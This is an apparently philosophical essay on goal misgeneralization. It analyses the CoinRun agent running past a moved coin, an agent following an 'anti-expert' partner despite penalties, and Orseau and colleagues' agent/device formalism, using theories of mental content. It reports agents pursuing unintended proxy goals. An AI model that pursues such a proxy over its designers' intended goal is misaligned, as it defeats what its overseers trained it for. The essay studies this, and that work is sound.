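On this account, a network trained by supervised learning to copy every move of Ada's agent would run past the coin in the same way but have no goal. Language models that have only learned to predict the next word have no goals either, so Gopher's "What's 6?" would not come from a goal of asking questions. A model that reinforcement learning has trained to carry out long tasks, in which its actions change what it sees next, could have goals. So could the CoinRun agent during the test, because Butlin thinks a system can still act after its training has stopped.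 But if Ada ran her agent in a copy of the game that gave no rewards, the agent could never achieve its goal, however many coins it collected.

Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed instead of habitual. So an agent could have reward as its goal in his sense even if nothing inside it represents reward. This makes his account compatible with Papineau's, which concerns what a particular internal state is for. It also means we can't use Butlin's account to determine whether the CoinRun agent's goal state is about the coin or the end of the level.

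### Sweetness and fitness

In Soares's comparison with evolution, the primate wanted food and sex and had no concept of genetic fitness. People who want sweet food may likewise be misrepresenting fitness, or they may want sweetness and get it.

Papineau's theory supports the second answer. He imagines "super-brains", creatures whose only basic aim is reproductive success and who calculate the best means to it each time they act. Our ancestors could not have done these calculations reliably, so natural selection gave them easier goals, such as food, warmth and sex, which correlated reasonably well with reproductive success. A super-brain might seek out ice cream as a means to having descendants, but it would stop as soon as it learned that ice cream didn't help. People want ice cream for its own sake, so they go on wanting it after they learn that it makes them fat, and they aren't misjudging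 a means to reproductive success. Similarly, the desire for sex has the further function of leading to conception, but sex without conception still satisfies it.

This shows how a selection process can make a proxy a goal in its own right. But sugar is a closer parallel to the coin than fitness is. Fitness is the end result in evolution, as reward is in CoinRun, and our ancestors had no way of perceiving it, whereas the agent could have learned to detect the coin on the screen. In our ancestors' surroundings, sweet foods usually contained sugar, much as the end of every training level contained a coin. Artificial sweeteners separate sweetness from sugar, as the test levels separated the end from the coin.

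Two people might pick up the same diet drink for different reasons. One wants something sweet without sugar, and she gets it. The other is a diabetic with dangerously low blood sugar, who wants sugar and has mistaken the can for ordinary cola. If they both read the label, only he will put the can down. The CoinRun agent has the coin in view and keeps running, which makes it look more like the woman. But if the agent can't detect the coin, it might instead be like a diabetic who can't read the label and so keeps the drink, even though he wants sugar.

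### When evolution and learning disagree

Suppose the woman has acquired a taste for one brand of diet drink. Evolution favoured a liking for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy. Learning strengthened her desire for this drink because it tasted sweet, although it supplied hardly any energy. The drink would satisfy her desire if learning determined what the desire was for, but never if the evolutionary purpose did.

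Papineau allows both learning and evolution to give desires their functions, so his theory needs a way of choosing between them. One solution is to say that learning explains why she desires this drink, while evolution explains why her brain treats sweetness as a reward. On this view, her desire is for the drink, and supplying energy is part of the reward system's function. Butlin similarly points out that forms of learning have their own functions, which come from natural selection or from a designer.

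The implications for AI depend on whether training is more like evolution or more like learning within a lifetime. If it is like evolution, the CoinRun agent resembles an animal that has inherited all its drives and learns nothing afterwards. If it is like learning, Ada's choice of reward rule resembles evolution's shaping of the brain's reward system. In that case, the diet drink is a misleading comparison, because its sweetness is still rewarding, whereas Ada's agent gets no reward for running to a bare wall. A better comparison is the shopper who goes to the shelf where the butter used to be. He may believe the butter is still there or just be following a habit, so the comparison doesn't settle the dispute.

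Selection can also favour a trait for different effects at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories from Paul Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith on which only recent selection determines a thing's function. These theories explain why a penguin's flippers don't have the function of flight, although selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying.

Suppose Ada trains her agent and gives it to Ben, who continues training it on the same levels but rewards it for reaching the end. The agent already does this well, so his rewards mostly preserve its behaviour. If an agent's goal is about whatever caused its recent rewards, its goal changes from the coin to the end of the level, although its behaviour and weights may hardly change. If its whole history counts, its goal state has two purposes, reaching the coin and reaching the end, which conflict once someone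 moves the coin. The problem doesn't arise if the goal state's specific function is to move the agent right, because both rules rewarded runs in which it did so.

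## Theories that fix content by present dispositions

Historical theories explain what a goal is about by how the agent came to have it. Some philosophers explain it instead by what the agent would do, or how it would change, if its circumstances were different. Agents with identical weights have the same dispositions, so dispositional theories tend to treat the twins alike. They can also assign content to the states of Swampman and of the random network that happened to match Ada's agent.

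### Asymmetric dependence

The best-known example is *asymmetric dependence*, which Fodor proposed to solve the disjunction problem. Cummins explains it in *Covariance II* using the person who takes shrews for mice. Shrews cause this person's "mouse" state only because they look like mice and mice cause it. If mice stopped causing the state, shrews would stop too. But if the person learned to tell the animals apart, mice would still cause the state and shrews would not. The effect of shrews depends on the effect of mice and not the other way round, so the state means "mouse" and a shrew triggers it in error.

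The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out the theory as three conditions. A state means A if:

1. It is a law that As cause the state.
2. If anything else, B, also causes the state, Bs do so only because As do, whereas As would still cause it if Bs did not.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so that if As lost their effect, Bs would lose theirs at once.

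Fodor needs the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating doesn't mean "food". The bell's effect depended on food while the dog was learning, which is not the kind of dependence Fodor means.

The same condition rules out the strongest historical argument for the misrepresentation reading. The CoinRun agent runs to the ends of levels because it found coins there in training, and on Millikan's theory this history makes its target signal about coins. On Fodor's theory, it matters only whether the agent's response to the end of a level currently depends on its response to coins.

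We can find out by asking which response would survive if the agent lost the other. Shah and colleagues did half of this test when they repeated the CoinRun experiment with an invisible coin. Over 1,000 episodes, their agent earned almost the same average reward as when it could see the coin. They infer that it had been getting coins only by bumping into them on its way to the end of the level. So its response to the end of the level doesn't depend on a response to the coin. For the other half, suppose the agent stopped responding to the ends of levels. It probably wouldn't respond to coins either, since a coin halfway along a level generally doesn't attract it. The target signal therefore means "end of the level", which supports the different-goal reading for both twins.

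This result is less secure if the coin has even a small effect of its own. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments missed the coin slightly less often than blind agents would have. If coins and walls each trigger the target signal independently, the signal means "coin or end of the level", and the agent would be right wherever it went.

The theory would support the misrepresentation reading for a different sort of agent. Suppose an agent chases any coin it can see, and heads for the end wall only when no coin is in sight, because it treats the wall as a sign of a coin. It would lose interest in walls if it lost interest in coins, but it would still chase coins if it learned that walls were an unreliable sign of them. Its signal would therefore mean "coin", and a wall with no coin nearby would trigger it in error.

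### Objections to Fodor's theory

Cummins objects that Fodor has to break the mouse and shrew connections in different ways to get the right answer. Shrews could stop causing the "mouse" state because they no longer looked like mice, or because that look no longer caused the state. Fodor must mean the first, since the second would stop mice causing the state too. But when he imagines mice no longer causing the state, he must mean that the look no longer causes it, since shrews would still trigger the state if mice had merely changed their appearance. Cummins admits that Fodor could simply stipulate how to break each connection, but doubts that such a carefully adjusted condition could explain why the state means "mouse".

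This objection is weak in the CoinRun case because coins and walls don't look alike. The agent would presumably still run to the end of the level if we hid the coin or altered the network to ignore the coin's appearance.

Another of Cummins's examples concerns a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews, and a girl called Broomhilda has never seen a mouse. She responds to shrews as she does only because the tribe needs mice, and she would respond to mice only because she has practised on shrews. Since each response depends on the other, Fodor's theory implies that her mental state means "shrew or mouse". Cummins thinks it means "mouse", and that shrews trigger it in error. Fodor can reply that only her present dispositions count, but Cummins finds this ad hoc.

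Ada's agent was also trained for a purpose, getting coins, that went beyond what it responded to. But Broomhilda knows that a shrew won't work in the potion. She has a way of thinking about mice that doesn't depend on recognizing one, and nothing suggests that the CoinRun agent has a similar way of thinking about coins.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised an objection that is more serious for neural networks. A well-placed electrode could produce almost any brain state, and its ability to do so wouldn't depend on the state's other causes, so condition 2 would hardly ever hold. Researchers can directly set the value of any unit in an artificial network, which would switch on the target signal even in an agent that had stopped responding to walls. Unless Fodor can exclude such causes, his theory gives the signal no content.

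Even without any interference, the wall affects the agent only through the pixels on the screen. If Ada redrew the walls, they would lose their effect on the signal, but the old pixel pattern would keep its effect. If the old pattern lost its effect, the walls would lose theirs too. By Fodor's conditions, the signal would then mean a pattern of pixels, not the end of the level. If many patterns can trigger the signal independently, none of them is fundamental, and the theory again gives the signal no content.

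Several critics also suspect that the theory is circular. Fodor wanted to explain what a state means by how its triggers depend on one another. For example, foxes trigger a "dog" state only because dogs do. But the natural explanation for this dependence is that people mistake foxes for dogs, which relies on the state already meaning "dog". With a network, one could look for an explanation in its wiring, such as a wall detector that affects behaviour only by activating a coin detector. That would show how one response depended on another without mentioning what either was about.

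### Buckner's forward-looking theory

Whereas Fodor considers which of an agent's responses depend on others, Cameron Buckner considers how the agent would revise its responses after finding that something was wrong. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) presents this as a way out of a dilemma for Dretske. If a state represents only what it correlated with perfectly during learning, its content may be definite, but learners rarely achieve a perfect correlation, because they make mistakes while learning, and people can go on improving for decades. If an imperfect correlation is enough, misrepresentation is possible, but a bird's "fly" state also correlates imperfectly with prey and with small, dark, moving specks, and nothing determines which of these is its content.

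Buckner's solution relies on systems that predict what they will sense next. In his example, a system takes a plastic decoy for a duck and, from what it has learned about ducks, expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it detects an error without anyone telling it that the object is a decoy. It may then give more weight to quacking, which decoys lack, and less to features that ducks and decoys share. With further errors and revisions, its internal state comes to track ducks more closely.

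Buckner's main model of this process is a network that Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers designed to explain how the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, contributes to learning. The network compares its prediction with the input it receives and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference. It has fewer internal units than inputs, so it can't store every pattern separately and has to group things by their consequences. Over time it tends to settle on groups of features that regularly occur together in its surroundings, and in simple cases these correspond to natural kinds.

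Buckner defines content by how such revisions are likely to change a state. Suppose a state currently responds to a group of features *F* in some environment. If error-correction revises the state, it is systematically likely to make the state a better indicator of some property *F*⁺ in that environment, and *F*⁺ is the state's content. *F*⁺ can differ from *F*, so the state can be wrong now. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to distinguish cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't show that her concept excluded tigers. But she was likely to learn the difference, so on Buckner's theory her concept already meant "cat" and she had made a mistake.

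The theory also suggests experiments. Ravens hide food and guard it more carefully when other ravens are watching. They might understand that others can see, or they might just react to the direction of another bird's gaze. Buckner worked with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber on an experiment in which ravens learned to spy on hidden food through a peephole. When the ravens later hid their own food near an open peephole and heard recordings of another raven, they behaved as if that raven could see them, although there was no gaze to react to. Buckner takes this flexible use of a new cue as evidence that they had already been representing seeing.

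A frog that never stops snapping at pellets, no matter how often they turn out not to be flies, has no content of this kind. Buckner allows that natural selection and simple conditioning may give its states simpler contents. He finds modest contents, such as "small, dark, moving speck", most plausible for inflexible creatures.

### Whose corrections count

The CoinRun agent's weights stay fixed during the test, so it can't revise its target signal. But Buckner's definition concerns how a state is likely to change *if* it changes. If Ada resumed training with coins in different places, the signal would probably come to track coins, so one might conclude that the signal was already about coins.

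But the correction would come from Ada's reward rule. Buckner excludes supervised learning because whoever supplies the correct answers has already decided what the state should represent. A reward is less informative than a correct answer, but Ada's rewards still depend on her decision to reward coins. If Ben resumed training on the same levels, his rule would reinforce running to the end. Counting these revisions would distinguish the twins, but only because the reward rule would then determine what their goals are about. If we don't count them, neither twin has any forward-looking content.

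On Buckner's theory, whether an agent is in error now depends on which revisions are likely, given how the agent learns and what its environment is like. The proposal about future selection instead makes present error depend on whether anyone actually retrains the agent.

### The agent that followed the wrong partner

An agent that receives evidence of its failure is a better test of these theories. Shah and colleagues' agent followed a partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order, and kept following even though it could observe its penalties.

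The agent comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a paper on training agents to learn by watching others. It moves around a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the world measured 32 by 32 metres and contained five spheres. The correct order for visiting the spheres is random and changes with each episode. The agent gets a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert partner was sometimes present to show the right order, but might disappear partway through the episode. Training also taught the network to predict the partner's position relative to the agent, but did not reward the agent for following the partner.

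Shah and colleagues kept the partner present throughout the test. They paired the agent with the expert, a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere, and ran 100 episodes with different random seeds for each pairing. Ideally, an agent paired with the anti-expert would follow it until the first penalty, then explore to find the right order. Instead, the agent kept following and scored far worse than one acting at random.

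Shah and colleagues describe the agent's unintended goal as imitating the demonstration. But the agent might still have been trying to visit the spheres in the right order and have trusted its partner to know that order. Similarly, a driver who follows her satnav past several signs pointing the other way to her hotel may just trust the satnav too much, rather than want to go wherever it sends her.

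The agent's weights were fixed during the test, but that doesn't fully explain why it didn't learn from its penalties. Unlike the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues, it has a memory. It can recall a demonstration long after the expert has left, and since the order changes with every episode, it must be able to pick up new information and act on it without any change in its weights.

A better explanation is that training never taught the agent to treat a penalty as evidence against its partner. Every partner it met in training knew the correct order, so it would have gained little by becoming suspicious of one. If the agent can't connect penalties with its partner's reliability, it will keep following whether following is its goal or only its means of finding the right order. Testing the agent without a partner would help show whether it can use penalties to work out the order. If it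 changes course after a penalty when alone, a general inability to learn from penalties can't explain why it fails to do so with a partner.

Buckner's theory counts against the view that the agent represents the correct next sphere, because he thinks we shouldn't attribute an ambitious content to an agent that can't improve even when it has strong evidence of error. But it doesn't follow that the agent's goal is to follow its partner. Like the frog, the agent may have no forward-looking content at all, and then we need another theory to determine what its states are about. The original researchers found individual units in the network that encoded social information and goal states. Those units would be a good place to look for a goal, but the label "goal states" doesn't settle whether they represent the correct sphere or the one the partner is heading for.

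Another of Shah and colleagues' agents did correct itself, because it never stopped learning. It earned a reward for each tree it chopped in a small grid with room for ten trees. New trees grew faster when more were left standing, so the best policy was to chop slowly when trees were scarce. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually destroyed all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees standing when few remained. When the researchers changed the rules so that no trees could grow back once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

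The first agent may not have been aiming at sustainable chopping all along. Training may have corrected its beliefs about how trees grow, or replaced a goal of chopping quickly with a better one. Buckner's theory is easier to apply to beliefs, since someone who learns to distinguish cats from tigers plausibly still has a concept of cats. He accepts that an unlikely series of revisions can change what a state is about. With goals, even likely revisions might do so, and then the agent's later goal would not show what its earlier one was. The agent that never recovered raises a further problem. It might have had the same capacity to learn as the agent that did, but its surroundings gave it no chance to correct itself.

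### Wrong throughout training

The possible mistakes discussed so far arise only when the agent meets something new. A different kind of mistake would be to misrepresent the target throughout training and still earn rewards. Mendelovici argues that theories like Fodor's, Dretske's and Millikan's make this almost impossible. She calls them *tracking theories* because they explain content by what a state detects or correlates with under certain conditions.

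Mendelovici's (2016) argument in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* depends on the difference between being reliable and being right. An admissions test might give the same person the same score every time and still fail to predict success at university. Similarly, if nothing is really coloured, you can still find your car by looking for something red, as long as it looks red to you each time. She defines reliable misrepresentation by three conditions: a state represents a property, the creature is wrong every time it uses the state to attribute that property to something, and these attributions reliably occur in the same kind of situation.

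Tracking theorists connect truth with some other kind of success, such as usefulness to the creature's ancestors or a strong causal connection. So if a state is false, something else must have gone wrong too. Mendelovici thinks there could be "clean" cases, in which a state is false but nothing else has gone wrong. Fodor's theory has the same difficulty as historical theories. On his theory, our colour experiences represent colours only if the effect of surfaces on those experiences depends on the effect of colours. If colours don't exist, they don't cause our colour experiences, but the surfaces of objects still do, so on Fodor's theory the experiences don't represent colours.

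Her argument applies to an agent's representation of its target, not to its goal, because desires can't be accurate or inaccurate. A signal that meant "coin there" would have been true in every training level, so an example needs a signal about something absent from all of them. Suppose the signal means "treasure chest there", and the agent takes every coin for a chest, runs to it and collects its reward. It is hard to see how the signal could mean this on a tracking theory, since there were no chests in training and the agent earned its rewards by running to coins.

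In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga (2014) replies that teleosemantics allows more error than this suggests. Cockroaches flee sudden movements of air, usually when there is no predator, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack. Mendelovici accepts this example, and her later definition excludes it by requiring that the creature be wrong every time. But Artiga also describes a toad raised in a laboratory, where the only small moving things are food pellets. Its ancestors survived by catching flies, so it misrepresents pellets as flies all its life, although eating them keeps it alive.

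An agent could be in the toad's position if it had first learned to find treasure chests in another game. When its CoinRun training began, its signal would still mean "chest there", and it would be wrong about every coin. But CoinRun training is itself a process of selection, so a historical theory would eventually imply that the signal meant "coin there". The agent would stop being mistaken even if it saw and did exactly the same things as before, just because its mistake had been useful for long enough. Mendelovici raises the same objection for misrepresentation that lasts over generations.

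Artiga agrees that teleosemantics rules out a mistake that survives selection in this way, but he thinks this merely restates the theory, since a state that represents whatever explains its selection can't represent something else. Mendelovici rightly answers that an immediate consequence of a theory can still be unacceptable. She objects to this one partly because it would let us infer from the usefulness of our colour experiences that objects are coloured, without examining any objects. Artiga replies that scientists already reason like this. For example, people who doubt that we evolved a fear of spiders point out that very few kinds of spider are poisonous. They assume that the fear would have evolved only if there had been enough dangerous spiders.

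Tracking theorists can give a better reply by asking what evidence could show that the signal means "chest". Mendelovici suggests that mistaken inferences can provide such evidence. People can recognize a dictionary in the dark by how heavy it feels, but may wrongly expect it to be hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps they represent heaviness as a property of the dictionary itself, when they actually detect its relation to the earth. Similarly, if an agent tried to unlock every coin it reached, that would be evidence that its signal means "chest". The CoinRun agent does nothing like this, so tracking theorists lose little by denying that its signal was false throughout training.

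Tracking theorists have another answer for an agent that did try to unlock coins. As Mendelovici acknowledges, they need not claim that every representation gets its content from tracking. An agent might get simple concepts of boxes, locks and gold that way and then combine them into a concept of a locked box of gold. It could apply this concept falsely to every coin in training, even if it had never come across a locked box of gold. A tracking theorist can therefore accept that an agent was wrong throughout training, provided that its representation of the target has parts with contents of their own. This answer doesn't help with colours if our representations of them are simple.

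## Theories that fix content by interpretation

Historical and dispositional theories both look for a fact about the CoinRun agent that determines whether its goal is about the coin or the end of the level. The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts instead with someone trying to understand the agent. In his view, an agent has whatever beliefs and goals best make sense of its behaviour, and no further fact makes an interpretation right or wrong.

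### The intentional stance

Dennett calls this way of explaining things the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. When we take the *physical stance*, we instead predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use three of Dennett's examples to show when each stance is useful. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the assumption that the stone wants to reach the ground, which would still leave us to explain why the path is curved. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of a network that plays Go would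 be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts the network's moves fairly well.

Philosophers call the general view *interpretationism*. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that this view doesn't require a belief to correspond to any particular thing inside the system. An interpretationist therefore doesn't need to find a target signal in the CoinRun agent's network before saying that the agent wants to reach the end of the level.

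*AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates two versions of the view. On the pure version, anything we can interpret as having a belief has it, which may mean that thermometers have beliefs. The supplemented version adds further conditions. Chalmers has suggested another way to avoid arguing about thermometers, by speaking of *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. He defines these terms the way interpretationists define belief and desire, but nobody who uses them has to agree that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the terms useful for language models.

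*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* criticises the idea that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance. Chemical explanations rest on principles that apply more widely, go deeper and can be more precise than those behind explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, so we need some reason to use the latter as well. The Go network suggests one, because someone who knew all its weights could calculate every move but might not notice that it would have found a different move if its opponent had blocked the one it made.

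### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's main example of error, in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), is a device he calls a "two-bitser", which accepts quarters in a drinks machine in the United States. Inserting a quarter puts the device into a state that Dennett labels Q. A metal slug of the right size and weight does the same, and we naturally say that the device has mistaken the slug for a quarter.

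Now suppose someone ships the two-bitser to Panama and installs it in a machine that takes quarter-balboas. These coins have a different design from US quarters but the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, so they also put the device into state Q. Although the device hasn't changed, Q is now correct when a quarter-balboa causes it and a mistake when a US quarter does, the reverse of what was true in the United States.

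Dennett concludes that only the purposes of the people who design, own and use the device make it a detector of one coin and not the other. Without those purposes, the disjunction problem returns, and Q means "quarter, quarter-balboa or slug".

The two-bitser in Panama is like Ada's agent when Ben uses it. The agent's run to a bare wall is an error relative to Ada's purposes but a success relative to Ben's. Dennett would reject the objection that this only describes what Ada and Ben want, and that the agent may also have a goal of its own by which we can judge it. He would reply that there is no such further standard, even for people.

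The controversial part of Dennett's view is his claim that the meaning of human thoughts is borrowed. He argues that natural selection built us as what the biologist Richard Dawkins calls "survival machines" for our genes, so our states have meaning only relative to what selection built them to do. Most philosophers would agree that a coin detector borrows its meaning from its users, but they think that human thoughts have meaning in their own right. According to Nanay (2006), people who want to put computers on a level with minds usually argue instead that a computer's states also have meaning in their own right. This is more plausible for systems that acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines, and the CoinRun agent, which learned to play from rewards, might be one.

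This resembles teleosemantics, except that Millikan and Neander each expect the history of selection to show what a frog's visual state represents. Dennett thinks that when the history supports two accounts of what a trait is for equally well, neither is the true one, and that the same goes for what a state means. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) complains that philosophers dismissed his argument as too radical, although it relied on uncontroversial biology, and says he still considers it a "sound sketch" of how meaning originates.

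### The tribe that says "glug"

In another of Dennett's examples, the members of a tribe sometimes come across an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes and call it "glug". The gas has always been methane. One day a visitor shows them acetylene, a different explosive gas, and they call that "glug" too. They are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon, a class that includes both gases.

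We can't decide whether "glug" means methane or gaseous hydrocarbons by assuming that words stand for natural kinds, because both seem to be natural kinds. The tribe knows no chemistry, and Dennett stipulates that nothing in its past behaviour or present dispositions favours either meaning. If its members learned chemistry, they would have to start using "glug" in one way or the other. But Dennett doubts that, before they learned it, there was a fact about whether they believed their marshes contained methane or a gaseous hydrocarbon.

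To apply Buckner's forward-looking theory, we would ask how the tribe is likely to revise its use of the word. That may depend on who teaches the tribe. A visitor who cared only about explosions might encourage its members to keep calling both gases "glug", just as Ben's rewards would encourage Ada's agent to keep running to the wall.

When the tribe calls acetylene "glug", this fits both the wider meaning and a mistaken use of the narrower one. The CoinRun agent's runs past misplaced coins, however, suggest that its goal is the end of the level rather than the coin, provided that it sees the test levels accurately.

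### A realist's reply

Realists in this dispute think that a state can have a definite content even if no interpreter could discover it. They deny that when two interpretations fit equally well, it follows that there is no fact about which is true. Nobody will ever find out how many fish were in the Thames at noon on 1 January 1500, but there was some number. Content would differ from the number of fish in this respect only if having a belief or desire consisted in being open to a certain interpretation, and a realist has no reason to grant that.

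Realists can also ask which facts the interpreter is allowed to use. Chalmers compares two versions of *radical interpretation*, which means working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Donald Davidson's interpreter knows only how the person behaves. David Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about the person, including everything that happens in their brain. Chalmers places Dennett in the behavioural tradition with Davidson, and says this tradition has gradually fallen out of favour. He thinks Lewis's project is more practical for AI systems than for people. We can't record everything in a person's brain, but we can know almost everything that a neural network computes.

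Two interpretations may fit an agent's behaviour equally well but differ in how well they fit its internal workings. Suppose two agents run past the coin in exactly the same way. One calculates an estimate of the coin's location, which always comes out as the right-hand end, and steers towards it. The other makes no such estimate and just moves right. Lewis's interpreter might say that only the first agent wants the coin and has a false belief about where it is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* applies a similar standard to language models, asking whether they have suitable internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

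However, nothing in the first agent's network labels its estimate "position of the coin". An estimate that always gives the right-hand end could equally be an accurate estimate of where the level ends. Similarly, an engineer who understood every part of the two-bitser still couldn't tell from its mechanism whether it was a detector of quarters or of quarter-balboas. So realists also need a theory of how facts about internal workings, perhaps together with facts about history or the environment, determine content. The theories philosophers have proposed imply different answers for the CoinRun agent.

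A realist can also accept some of Dennett's examples of indeterminacy. "Glug" may be indeterminate between methane and gaseous hydrocarbon because the tribe has never had reason to distinguish them. It doesn't follow that every state is indeterminate between every pair of contents that someone could defend.

### Agents and devices

Machine learning definitions of goal misgeneralization are interpretationist in method, whatever the researchers who proposed them think about realism. Shah and colleagues say that the intentional stance inspired their notion of behaviour that is consistent with a goal, and they accept that the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals. They chose examples in which the model did almost as well as possible on some non-trivial task in the new situation, which let them treat that task as the model's goal.

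Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization uses a method that Orseau and colleagues developed to turn Dennett's two stances into a calculation. The method describes a system either as a *device*, by a rule for how it responds to inputs, or as an *agent*, by the reward it tries to obtain. An observer then compares how well the two kinds of description predict what the system does.

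Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. The *agent mixture* is

*A*(τ) = Σ *P*(τ | *R*) *η*(*R*),

where the sum runs over possible reward functions *R*. *P*(τ | *R*) is the probability that an agent pursuing *R* would produce the trajectory, and *η*(*R*) is the probability the observer gave to *R* beforehand. The *device mixture* is

*D*(τ) = Σ *P*(τ | *d*) *η*(*d*),

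where the sum runs over possible devices *d*. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is *A*(τ) / (*A*(τ) + *D*(τ)). On this definition, a policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment and *A*(τ) is on average greater than *D*(τ). The observer can then work out which reward the agent seems to be pursuing from

*P*(*R* | τ) ∝ *P*(τ | *R*) *η*(*R*).

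A reward becomes more probable if an agent pursuing it would have been likely to produce that trajectory.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a 20-by-20 grid. They generated four kinds of path by simple rules instead of training agents. In the ordinary case, the target was on a fixed square and the path took the shortest route to it. To imitate goal misgeneralization, they moved the target but still generated the shortest path to its old square. To imitate a failure of capability, they generated random moves for 50 steps, but if the path crossed a memorized route, it followed that route to the target. In the robust case, the path led to the target wherever it was.

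| Kind of path | −log *A*(τ) | −log *D*(τ) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means that the mixture predicted the paths better. As Langosco and colleagues wanted, the method assigned a probability of 0.9999 to the misgeneralizing policy being an agent and 0.0674 to the incapable policy being one, although a rule for finding shortest paths had produced the misgeneralizing behaviour. A realist would conclude that the test can't establish that a system wants anything. Dennett would see no problem, because treating the system as an agent predicts where it will go.

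The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. In this test, a device could respond only to the kind of square directly in front of it, in the direction of its last move. No such device can reach one particular square from every starting point in the grid, so the agent mixture easily outperformed the devices. Orseau and colleagues had earlier tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 940 to 1. When it followed the walls, the method classified it as a device, although one might have said that it wanted to avoid them. A device that turns when it faces a wall predicted its path much better.

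The CoinRun agent might be more like the wall-follower, because "press right, and jump at obstacles" is also a simple rule for responding to inputs. If an observer gave such rules a high prior probability, the device mixture might predict the CoinRun runs better. CoinRun, the standard example of goal misgeneralization, would then not meet the formal definition. Langosco and colleagues calculated the mixtures only for the grid. They say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments and that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues also tested their method only in small gridworlds.

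Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer, and therefore call the probability subjective. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further, holding that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent and questioning whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle.

### Three runs past the coin

The posterior over rewards seems to offer a way to choose between the two readings of the CoinRun agent. To test this, suppose an observer considers two hypotheses, that the agent wants the coin and that it wants the right-hand end of the level. Both assume that the agent sees the level accurately. The observer starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule after each episode, multiplying them by the ratio of the probabilities of what happened under the two hypotheses.

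In training, the coin is at the right-hand end, so both hypotheses predict the same runs. If the agent has a 0.95 probability of reaching the end under each hypothesis, a successful run multiplies the odds between them by 0.95/0.95 = 1. The odds are still even after a million training episodes.

Then the observer watches test levels with the coin halfway along. If the agent wants the coin, the probability that it will skip it is 0.05, to allow for the occasional blunder. If it wants the end, the probability is 0.9, because it will sometimes touch the coin by accident. Each skip multiplies the odds that the agent wants the end by 0.9/0.05, or 18. After three skips the odds are 18³, or 5,832, to 1, so the observer is 99.98% sure that the agent wants the end of the level.

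But the observer has left out the hypothesis that the agent wants the coin and believes that coins are always at the right-hand end, whatever is on the screen. Such an agent would go to the end of the level, so this hypothesis also gives skipping the coin a probability of 0.9. Each run multiplies the odds between this hypothesis and "wants the end" by 0.9/0.9, so the odds never change.

If the observer had started by giving each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third, the same three episodes would have put the probability that the agent wants the end at just under 50%, and the probability that it wants the coin, with or without the false belief, at just over 50%. Another thousand runs past the coin would bring both figures closer to 50% but never take either past it. The runs are strong evidence against an agent that both wants the coin and knows where it is, but they don't show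 whether the agent lacks the want or the knowledge.

The same omission affects the gridworld test. Langosco and colleagues included every accessible square and the target, wherever it was, as possible goals. They assumed that an agent seeking the target would know its position, so no candidate wanted the target but had a false belief about its location. Given a path to the old square, the calculation could therefore only classify the agent as wanting to go there or as a device. Orseau and colleagues' general method allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment, so one could add false beliefs to the calculation. It would then give a probability for each combination of belief and goal, with the same ties.

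### Breaking the tie with simplicity

The observer could still prefer one of the tied hypotheses for being simpler. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ for a hypothesis whose description takes *n* bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. If the false belief adds seven bits to the description, the odds are 128 to 1 in favour of "wants the end" before the observer sees any runs. The odds stay the same afterwards because both hypotheses predict the same evidence. This is an exception to Orseau and colleagues' claim that the influence of such prior weights quickly vanishes as evidence accumulates.

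How many bits a description takes also depends on which things its language has words for, so a different language might narrow or remove the gap. For a realist, the 128 to 1 figure is a guess about a hidden fact and could be wrong. An interpretationist can say that simplicity is part of what makes an interpretation the best one, and that the agent therefore wants the end of the level. If neither interpretation is better overall, the interpretationist will say that there is no fact to be found.

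### Why behaviour fixes belief and desire only together

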